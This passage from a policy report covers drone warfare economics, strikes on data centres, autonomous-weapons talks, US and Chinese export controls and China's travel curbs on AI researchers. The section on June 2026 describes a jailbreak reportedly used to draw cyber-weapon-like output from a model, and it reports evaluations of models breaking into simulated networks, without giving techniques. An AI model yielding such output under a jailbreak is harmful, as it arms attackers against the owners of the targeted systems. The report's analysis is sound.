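A jammer drowns out the signals a weapon depends on, so that a drone pilot loses the picture or a satellite-guided weapon loses its position. The clearest figures on falling accuracy are for the American-designed GMLRS rocket rather than for drones. Ukrainian forces told researchers from RUSI, a British defence institute, that nearly 70 per cent of these rockets hit their targets in 2022. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that the rate fell to around 30 per cent in 2023–2024 and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. Jamming was an important cause, but Russia also got better at shooting the rockets down. According to the same article, around 10 per cent of Ukraine's strike drones get through those air defences and reach their targets.

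FPVs also often miss. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI estimated in February 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPVs failed to reach their targets. In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) reported that autonomous guidance raised success rates from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent.

Raising the success rate from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones an army needs for each hit from 6.7 to 1.3. If an unguided drone costs $400, a hit costs about $2,670, so guidance would save money if it added less than $1,600 to the price of each drone. It would also save pilots' time. But Bondar's figures are reported estimates rather than the results of a controlled trial, and guided drones may go to better crews or easier targets. The true gain could therefore be much smaller, though guidance could still be worth paying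 for.

Armies can also avoid jamming without AI. Some drones unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them, and the pilot steers through the cable instead of by radio. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, describes Russian forces using these drones against Ukrainian supply lines. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag, but its success shows that the side with better AI will not necessarily be better at overcoming jamming.

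### A cost exchange

*Ukraine Kills Russia’s $19M Mi-28 Helicopter With $400 FPV Drone* (Chiu, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone destroyed the Russian attack helicopter in July 2026. Ukraine could have used 47,500 such drones to destroy it without spending more than Russia lost. This comparison overstates the drones' advantage, because helicopters seldom come within their range and the $400 price excludes crew and training. News reports also tend to cover hits rather than misses.

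Now suppose the helicopter had interceptors to protect it. Press reports in 2025 priced the Sting, a Ukrainian drone that rams other drones, at about $2,500. If each FPV has a 20 per cent chance of destroying the helicopter, the expected loss from each one is $3.8 million. An interceptor that works 70 per cent of the time prevents $2.66 million of that loss, over a thousand times its own price, so the defender should fire.

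The defender can still lose a long contest. Stopping each FPV drone takes about $3,570 in interceptors, nine times what the attacker paid, so an attacker with similar factories can exhaust the defender's stock. Against larger drones, the defender can spend less than the attacker. CSIS estimated in 2025 that one of Russia's Shahed-type attack drones cost about $35,000, ten times as much as stopping it with a Sting, an interceptor drone designed for such targets. Using one Patriot missile, at around $4 million, against each of Russia's 55,000 drones in 2025 would have cost $220 billion, which helps explain why Ukraine developed interceptor drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes their role in the air war of 2026.

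### What frontier models add

Guidance software has to recognise a vehicle on video and steer towards it. A small specialised model can do this on a cheap chip inside the drone. A frontier model runs on racks of data-centre chips, and a drone could reach it only over a radio link that can be jammed. The most capable AI is therefore mostly absent from the drone itself.

A country can therefore lead in frontier AI and trail in drone production, or the reverse. The United States has the strongest frontier models and Ukraine has no frontier developer, but Zakharchenko reports that in July 2026 the Pentagon admitted American drone production was far behind Ukraine's. Part of the gap is due to demand, since the United States is not using up thousands of FPVs a day. Chatham House separates the race to develop frontier AI from the races to spread it through the economy and to find uses for it, and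 thinks China and smaller countries are better placed in the last two. It did not study how well military AI works in battle.

The number of drones an army can field depends more on its supply of factories, batteries, motors and magnets than on the quality of its AI models. China makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries and rare-earth magnets, so it could have a large advantage in a long drone war even if its AI models remained some months behind America's.

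Frontier AI could help drone warfare mainly through the work done around each flight. A general model could design airframes, rewrite control software after the enemy changes its jamming, search thousands of hours of video for targets or plan raids that avoid air defences. It could also label images to train the small model that runs on the drone. Armies have reason to want all this, although Anthropic refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons.

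How much frontier AI would help an army depends on what is slowing the army down. Suppose an improved drone takes 100 days to reach the front, with 20 spent on software and 80 on parts, assembly and training. If AI makes the software work ten times faster, the total falls only to 82 days. For a change that is nearly all software, such as a new way to navigate without satellites, the split might be 80 days on software and 20 on everything else, and the total would fall to 28. A lead in frontier AI should therefore speed up adaptation and command more than it increases the number of drones. The lead may also be brief, because an army without a frontier developer can download an open-weight model that is only a few months behind.

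### Strikes on data centres

Drones have already been used in the contest over compute. On March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS said that drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported structural damage and power cuts, and Kahn (2026) described outages in banking and payments. A month later, drone activity disrupted AWS's Bahrain region again, according to Di Pasquali's *AWS Bahrain region “disrupted” by drone activity* (2026).

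*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news analysis, suggests that the strikes may be the first to target data centres in a war. It adds that the American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, but that the military did not disclose whether the strikes affected its operations. According to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain*, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked the Bahrain site because it handled American military computing. Amazon said the drone in Bahrain landed near the building, not on it.

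No report suggests that anyone was training a frontier model at these sites. The strikes therefore show little about whether a state would bomb a rival's AI project in peacetime, as MAIM requires, but they show that a country without a leading air force can put large commercial data centres out of action. A drone's small warhead cannot destroy a whole campus, but damaging the campus's power supply or cooling can stop even undamaged chips from running.

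The law of war allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to an enemy's military action, if destroying them brings a definite military advantage and the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. A data centre that serves both an army and a country's banks is a difficult case. As AI companies take on more military work, attacks on their buildings become easier to justify, which also puts their civilian customers at risk.

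### Whether drones make escalation more likely

Because drones are cheap, a government can attack more often and for smaller reasons. In Clingendael's imagined future, autonomous weapons spread beyond traditional armies and the threshold for pre-emptive and preventive strikes falls. Cheap drones can also reach targets that are very dangerous to attack. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than a hundred drones into Russia in lorries and attacked bombers from Russia's nuclear forces. Russia responded with conventional attacks, which is reassuring, but another government might have taken such a raid for the start of an attempt to disarm it.

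Leaders are more willing to send an aircraft into danger when it has no pilot, but they also have less reason to retaliate if they lose it. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

Drone attacks are also harder to deny than in the Rotterdam story. Small drones have a short range, so someone has to launch them nearby, and their wreckage contains parts and software that investigators can trace. But many countries buy the same parts, and investigators who identify the model may still not know who sent it. Attackers sometimes want the credit, and Ukraine quickly claimed responsibility for the raid on the bombers.

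Jervis argued that the security dilemma eases when defence has the advantage and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Short-range drones seem to meet the first condition in Ukraine, where they help both armies hold their ground. A neighbour with a million short-range FPV drones is less alarming than one with a million long-range drones, but smuggling weakens this distinction, since a lorry can bring a short-range drone within reach of almost any target.

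### Talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on binding rules to begin by the end of 2026. In August the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding agreement should contain, and in October it argued for rules again in *AI will not set its own limits in warfare. States must* (2026).

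Before a conference in Geneva that November, Brazil and six other countries proposed opening negotiations. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). Russia rejected the word "negotiate", Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. On November 21 the parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without settling whether it would be binding.

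Some observers want willing states to write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. This would remove Russia's veto but leave the main producers outside. Security fears can also weaken such a treaty. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Verification would be harder than for mines. Two drones might differ only in a software setting that determines whether a person must approve each attack, and a soldier could change it in the field. Inspectors could not verify compliance by counting drones. They might do better to examine records of who approved each strike, but an army would have to keep those records and show them to foreigners during a war.

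## Export controls on chips and models

Chips are easier to control than drone software because customs officers can stop a crate of chips at a port, while inspectors would struggle to check a software setting in a drone. The United States has relied on this since October 2022, when it began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. By December 2026 it had tried to control nearly every physical and digital part of a frontier model, and for 18 days it controlled access to two finished models.

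### How an export control works

An export control requires government permission before certain goods, software or know-how can leave a country. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of products with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether the item is on a list that defines entries in technical terms, so a chip's speed can determine whether it is listed. The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer (the "end user") and the purpose. A server that could be sent to a hospital in Norway without a licence may need one if the buyer is on the Entity List, the bureau's list of foreign organisations it distrusts.

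American export controls also cover some goods that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS claims authority over many products that foreign factories make with American software or machinery. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses such tools, so a Taiwanese manufacturer may need BIS's permission to ship a chip to Shanghai.

Under the deemed export rule, a company in Texas that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer on a work visa has exported it to China. Permanent residents are exempt.

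BIS can also impose a control immediately by sending a company a private "is-informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for whatever the letter names. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* describes such letters as a fairly regular tool for restricting chip sales to China, and often a first step towards a public rule.

### From machines to models

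Governments can intervene earliest by restricting chip-making equipment. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, and the Dutch government has not let it sell them to China. Chinese factories have to repeat several steps on older machines instead, which costs more and spoils more chips. Such a ban works slowly, but it limits every chip a country might make for itself.

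Finished chips are easy to define, so chipmakers can easily design around limits on them. The 2022 limits combined a chip's computing speed with the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, slowed the connections and kept selling to China. After BIS closed that gap in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which does only about 15 per cent of the arithmetic of its H100 chip but has fast memory, so it is better at running models than at training them. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, equivalent in computing power to only about 220,000 H100s.

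A Chinese company that cannot import chips can rent them in Malaysia, and then only data crosses the border. This was generally legal until November 2026. BIS had long held that using software remotely was not an export, so its new rule applies to the chips in the data centre. The operator now needs a licence if it uses them to provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China, so it has to know who its customers are.

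Export control law applies easily to model weights because they are files that someone can send. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, to the control list. The rule left out open-weight models, which anyone abroad could already download. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

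The remaining case is access to a running model, where a user of Claude or ChatGPT sends a question and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Until June 2026 no government had used export controls to block such access.

### Four years of American rules

The first controls came after Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued that advanced computing was a matter of national security. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a policy of helping American companies reach very powerful AI first while slowing China down. The effort to slow China down has changed direction several times.

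| Date | American measure | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips and chip-making tools going to China | Nvidia designed chips just under the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits that covered those chips | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| January 2025 | Caps on chips for most countries, and the first control on weights | Dropped in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Lifted in July 2025, after which China restricted imports |
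| September 2025 | Controls extended to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Suspended in November 2025 |
| December 2025 | President Trump agreed to sales of the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese buyers | BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026 |
| June 2026 | Licences for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrawn after 18 days |
| November 2026 | Controls on remote access, and licences for five more countries | In force |

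Most of the current controls on chips come from the rule of November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule restored licence requirements for several groups of countries that the United States considers risky, including China. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS feared that buyers there were passing chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States can still bring chips into those five countries without a licence, but the exporter must report the sale. The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled when its designer isn't on an approved list.

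BIS issued this rule, but BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it. The ownership rule of September 2025 remains suspended until January 10, 2027, under BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). No American export control currently covers model weights or access to a running model as such.

### China's counter-controls

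China restricts exports of materials more than exports of machines. It refines most of the world's gallium and germanium, which are used in radar, fibre-optic cable and some chips. It began requiring export licences for both in August 2023. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced new chip controls, China banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightened checks on graphite.

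In October 2025 China went further with new rules on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. The rules, China's version of the foreign direct product rule, would have covered foreign-made goods in which Chinese material made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. China also restricted the technology for mining and refining rare earths and for making magnets, since a rival with the know-how could build its own industry.

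Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of that month, and each side suspended some of its measures for a year. In November 2026 they renewed parts of the truce for only two months. China's ban on gallium and the other materials is now suspended until January 27, 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). China also extended its suspension of measures against 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), and against another 11 on its "unreliable entity list". These suspensions expire at about the same time as the American suspension of the ownership rule, so either government could reimpose many of its restrictions in January.

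Minerals give China quick leverage because factories run down their stocks within months. The leverage should fade as other countries open refineries, which takes years but, unlike catching up with ASML, doesn't require inventing anything.

### How much smuggling there is

Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's, which implies that China held about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute.

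Epoch based its figure for smuggled chips on two estimates. The first started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing or been diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch adjusted this total for false allegations and undetected smuggling, assuming that investigators had most likely found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, and reached a middle estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000.

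Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the allegations. In one, American prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, though the indictment specifically places only $510 million of it in China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies wrongdoing. If either case failed, the first route would produce a much lower figure.

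Other evidence points the same way. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but it called the data patchy. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' records of the same trade often differ, but seldom by a factor of six.

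Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that the company's best chips were reaching China this way. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled". According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, but Nvidia didn't stop selling to it until June 2025, at least five months later. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. His admission ends the argument over whether large-scale smuggling happens, but it doesn't help to choose between estimates of 290,000 and 1.6 million smuggled chips.

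### Whether the controls have slowed China

China's own chips are a poor substitute so far. According to Epoch AI, the equipment controls make it expensive to produce chips in huge numbers, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and badly documented. A shortage of fast memory also limits how many chips Huawei can assemble. CNAS averaged several forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output and got 390,000 H200-equivalents. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, and Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google between July and September 2026 alone, by Epoch AI's count.

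This large hardware gap has produced a much smaller gap in models. In July 2026 the British and American government testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises the results. On a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into, K3 typically reached step 17, while the top American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. On a test with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest closed models did so about 20 times.

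Two months later the gap had narrowed. An American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this to argue that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its example implies a gap of about five months, so the claim depends mainly on whether a lead of that length is safe. A five-month lead in hacking is valuable only if defenders use that time to fix their software.

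The evidence on how China would have fared without export controls is indirect and mixed. Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys only half to two-thirds as many. Buyers wouldn't pay this much if Huawei's chips were just as good, which suggests that the controls matter. Epoch also expects Chinese developers to keep training on Western chips for the next few years whenever they can get them. China would therefore probably have had far more compute without the controls.

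When the US lifted its restrictions on the H20 chip in July 2025, China restricted imports of it, apparently to keep customers for its own chip industry. Some of China's chip shortage is therefore the result of Chinese policy. Critics of the US controls add that they created this protected market and pushed Chinese researchers to get more out of each chip. Defenders reply that China was subsidising chips long before the 2022 controls and that researchers everywhere want efficiency. The dispute is partly about timing. A control that leaves China with less compute in 2026 might still leave it with a stronger chip industry in 2032, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon one expects the most dangerous AI.

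### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Secretary Lutnick that required a licence for any foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not sort hundreds of millions of users by nationality that evening, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and said it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. But according to David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief AI adviser, a trusted partner had shown how to get something like a cyber weapon out of Fable, and Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or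 to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Tech Policy Press mentions another possible trigger, a fear that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but that account has a single source.

If the government was worried about the jailbreak, restricting access by nationality was an odd response, because an American criminal could use the same trick and a foreign spy could use an American's account. The government seems to have chosen this remedy because export law, which deals with foreigners, allowed it to act within hours. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which encouraged suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic for its quarrel with the Pentagon.

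On June 26, Lutnick wrote again. Certain trusted partners, including their foreign staff, could use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it. Fable 5 remained unavailable. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request. OpenAI had received no letter, but Anthropic's example may have been enough to make it comply.

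Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. By then, Anthropic had agreed to let federal agencies test its frontier models before release. It also promised to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Woodward and Rogoyski report that Fable 5 returned to users abroad on July 1 with tighter guardrails, and that the government had published no criteria for its original order.

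### Is an answer an export?

The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the 2018 act that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might help the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, and nobody had used it before to require licences for every foreigner.

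Both grounds require an export. Access by a foreign user inside the United States counts as one only if Anthropic "releases" controlled technology to that person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not, because the user never sees the weights, the design or the source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not alone a release. Access by users abroad is also hard to treat as an export, because BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 found that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it.

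The government's best reply is that a rival with enough access to a model can use distillation to copy some of what its weights contain. But the deemed export rule already allows a similar leak when it takes a lot of work. The rule covers a program's source code but not the finished version that runs on a computer, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from that version.

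Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that might succeed. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some hacking tools are controlled items. If the model gives a user in Moscow working code to break into a power company, that answer could itself be an export, whatever the model's own status.

The letter treated three different kinds of case alike. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic who copies the weights has received controlled technology, if the weights are on a control list. The user in Moscow may have received some too. A student in Toronto who asks Fable to explain photosynthesis has received nothing that export law has ever covered, and under the rules as BIS had applied them for 17 years, Fable's answer is not an export. Most of what the letter stopped was closer to the student's case than to the other two.

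The government withdrew the order a week after a customer sued, before any court had settled the matter. The 2018 act exempts BIS from most ordinary court review, so a weak argument might have stood for a long time.

### What allies learned

Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost access to the two models without notice or compensation, and initially with no exception for allies. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode to satellite navigation. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate and kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. It never cut off its allies, but Europe still spent billions on its own system, Galileo.

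Few countries could build an AI equivalent of Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, because frontier training costs too much. The cheap alternative is a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody can switch off once a user has downloaded it. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will make that choice, and the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) thinks customers in Europe and Asia have already begun looking for alternatives. Neither gives figures, and 18 days is a short time to change suppliers.

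On November 20, 2026, the House committee and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported that American companies had chosen Chinese models, without any ban pushing them to, because the models were cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Their investigation began in April, two months before the letter to Anthropic, and examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, use Chinese models. The committees admit that the United States has no open-weight model that matches the Chinese ones at their price.

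They compare the trend to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. A model is harder to remove, because a company can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without mentioning where it came from. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists some of the report's 12 recommendations, under which the government would support American open-weight models, require an inventory of the AI inside a product and bar Chinese models from federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure.

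That last proposal is an export control in reverse, since it would keep a rival's technology out. The report's security evidence is uneven. It describes a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool and a DeepSeek model. The break-ins show that criminals can misuse an open model, but not that an American company endangers itself by running one. The report's warning about dependence is more convincing. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company could still run a model whose weights it already had, but it might not be able to get the next version.

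### The case for and against

Supporters say first that controls buy time. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months. If China's stock grows at that rate, halving it sets the country back by about nine months. Losing the smuggled third would cost it

9 × log₂(1.5) ≈ 5.3 months

which gives an idea of what better enforcement might be worth. The sum ignores better algorithms and distillation, both of which shorten the delay.

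Export controls might also keep AI away from foreign armies. They do little to limit drones, whose guidance software runs on small, cheap chips, but more to limit projects that need thousands of large chips, such as automated hacking. Even against automated hacking, their record is poor. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, yet by late 2026 the American standards institute had rated its latest model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations.

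The third benefit, leverage, conflicts with delay and denial. A government can bargain with a control only if it is willing to lift it, while delay and denial require keeping the control whatever the other side offers. The suspended ownership rule was a bargaining chip of this kind. When controls on the H20 and H200 also became negotiable, Chinese buyers had reason to expect that any ban might be temporary, and American officials found it harder to persuade allies to give up sales. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that adaptation and a growing grey market will get round any single point of control, and recommends several layers instead.

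Lost sales hurt Nvidia, but they cost the United States less than it seems, because while AI chips are scarce, a chip that doesn't go to China usually goes to another buyer. Huang's better argument is that America gains if the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Every Chinese developer who learns to use Huawei's software weakens America's position, which would be hard to win back.

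Critics also fear that controls provoke China. China Books Review's *Before parity* predicts that Beijing would see tighter chip controls as a breach of the Busan truce. The November rule was a fair test of that prediction. Five days after it took effect on November 19, China still extended its suspension of the mineral ban, though Beijing may be waiting for January. The scenario "Arms Race" raises a slower danger, that China has less to lose by attacking Taiwan if it is cut off from the island's chips.

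The oldest objection to export controls is that knowledge spreads despite them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, and the history of encryption supports their argument. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, but researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and by 2000 the government had given up most of the restrictions. Anyone could run encryption on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a building full of chips, which governments can restrict. But hardware controls do not stop engineers from taking what they know to another country.

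## Travel controls on AI researchers

Travel controls limit where people with valuable knowledge may go or work. They are meant to fill a gap left by export controls, which kept Dutch extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China but did not stop the chip engineer Liang Mong-song from working there. Liang helped build up the Taiwanese company TSMC, left it in 2009, joined its rival Samsung, and in 2017 became joint head of SMIC in Shanghai. SMIC later made advanced chips without the Dutch machines. Travel controls hardly appear in the written scenarios, but China had begun to use them on AI researchers by 2026.

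| Control | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exit ban | Stops a person from leaving the country | Two co-founders of the AI company Manus in 2026 |
| Prior approval | Requires official permission for each trip | Leading AI staff at private Chinese companies, according to press reports |
| Surrender of passports | Lets an employer hold passports and return them for approved trips | Senior executives of Chinese state companies |
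| Entry and visa limits | Keep foreigners out, or delay them | The American ban on some Chinese graduate students |
| Bars on foreign nationals | Keep foreigners already in the country off certain projects | The June 2026 order that shut Anthropic's foreign staff out of two models |

A requirement to get prior approval for travel amounts to an exit ban if the authority always refuses. A requirement to surrender passports is harder to challenge than either, because the traveller may never receive a decision to appeal against.

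### Knowledge in people's heads

In 1974 the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found that none had succeeded from published papers alone, and that every successful laboratory had been in personal contact with people who had already built the laser.

An AI paper describes the method that worked, but the researchers who wrote it also remember what failed and how to spot a training run that is going wrong. Suppose a laboratory tried 20 methods at $5 million each and only one worked. A rival testing the same methods in random order would spend an average of $47.5 million on failures before finding it. Hiring a researcher who remembers the answer would save the rival that money, which helps explain why Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million in 2025. The American deemed export rule covers some of this knowledge,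 but it doesn't stop researchers from travelling abroad.

### Approvals in China and the Manus case

Beijing has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and executives of state companies. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, but had not forbidden such trips. Some engineers at private companies also had to report their trips.

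In May 2026 Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed permission to go abroad. Chinese officials were choosing people by their importance to the country rather than by rank or employer, and had told some founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them. The report relied on anonymous sources, who could not say how many people the rule covered. The ministry and both companies did not respond to questions.

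The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* adds that researchers had to hand their passports to their employers. It cites the same Bloomberg report, which describes that practice only at state companies and among party officials. The evidence that private firms collect passports is therefore weaker than the evidence that they require travel approvals.

In March 2026 China barred the chief executive of Manus from leaving the country, according to press reports that the Japanese trade-control centre CISTEC cites in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026). Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. It started in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. The Financial Times reported that the ban covered two co-founders while officials investigated the sale. In April Beijing demanded that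 Meta undo the purchase, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026).

The founders had moved their company's legal home, but Beijing still had power over them personally. The ban therefore gave China leverage over a deal between an American company and a Singaporean one, whether or not it also protected secrets.

Press reports differ on whether Meta's purchase of Manus caused the wider curbs. In May Bloomberg's sources said the two were not necessarily linked, but by September Bloomberg was reporting that the sale had increased officials' fears of losing technology and talent. Beijing had been discouraging travel to America since 2025, before the purchase, so the sale more likely led it to tighten an existing policy than to start a new one.

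### The law that China published

On July 31, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, published Order No. 841, a set of new rules on leaving and entering the country. Premier Li Qiang had signed it nine days earlier, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). Much of the order concerns false visa applications, travel agents and warnings about dangerous destinations. Article 4 matters most for AI researchers because it lets the commerce ministry and other departments stop citizens from leaving if they violate export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

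The article sets no maximum length for such a ban, although bans on its other grounds last six months to three years. Article 6 requires the authorities to explain a ban in writing and say how to contest it, except where this could affect national security, an exception that could cover most AI cases.

Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, say in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that Article 4 requires an actual violation and that officials may not stop someone from leaving solely because of their job or employer. CISTEC reads the article as a clear basis for exit bans on people who might endanger national security, even if they have committed no such violation. The wording supports Song and Guan, but the dispute matters less because of an older law. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law already lets government departments stop any citizen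 whose departure may endanger national security or interests, with no violation required. Beijing could therefore have required DeepSeek's staff to get travel approval even without the new order, and it acted against Manus's founders before the order existed.

Order 841 adds a direct link between export control and the right to travel, so a longer export list means more ways to lose that right. On October 16 China proposed restricting or banning the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Tech Exports, Including AI, Sparks National Security Concerns* (2026). The draft may restrict models with more than 2 trillion parameters (weights). If the draft becomes law, a researcher who explains a listed technique to a colleague in Singapore might commit the violation that Article 4 requires. Song and Guan already advise companies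 to check whether conversations could count as transfers of controlled technology.

ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at illegal activity rather than ordinary travellers. But the political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that outsiders would learn how China used its "wide remit" only once there were cases, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

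### Spouses and children

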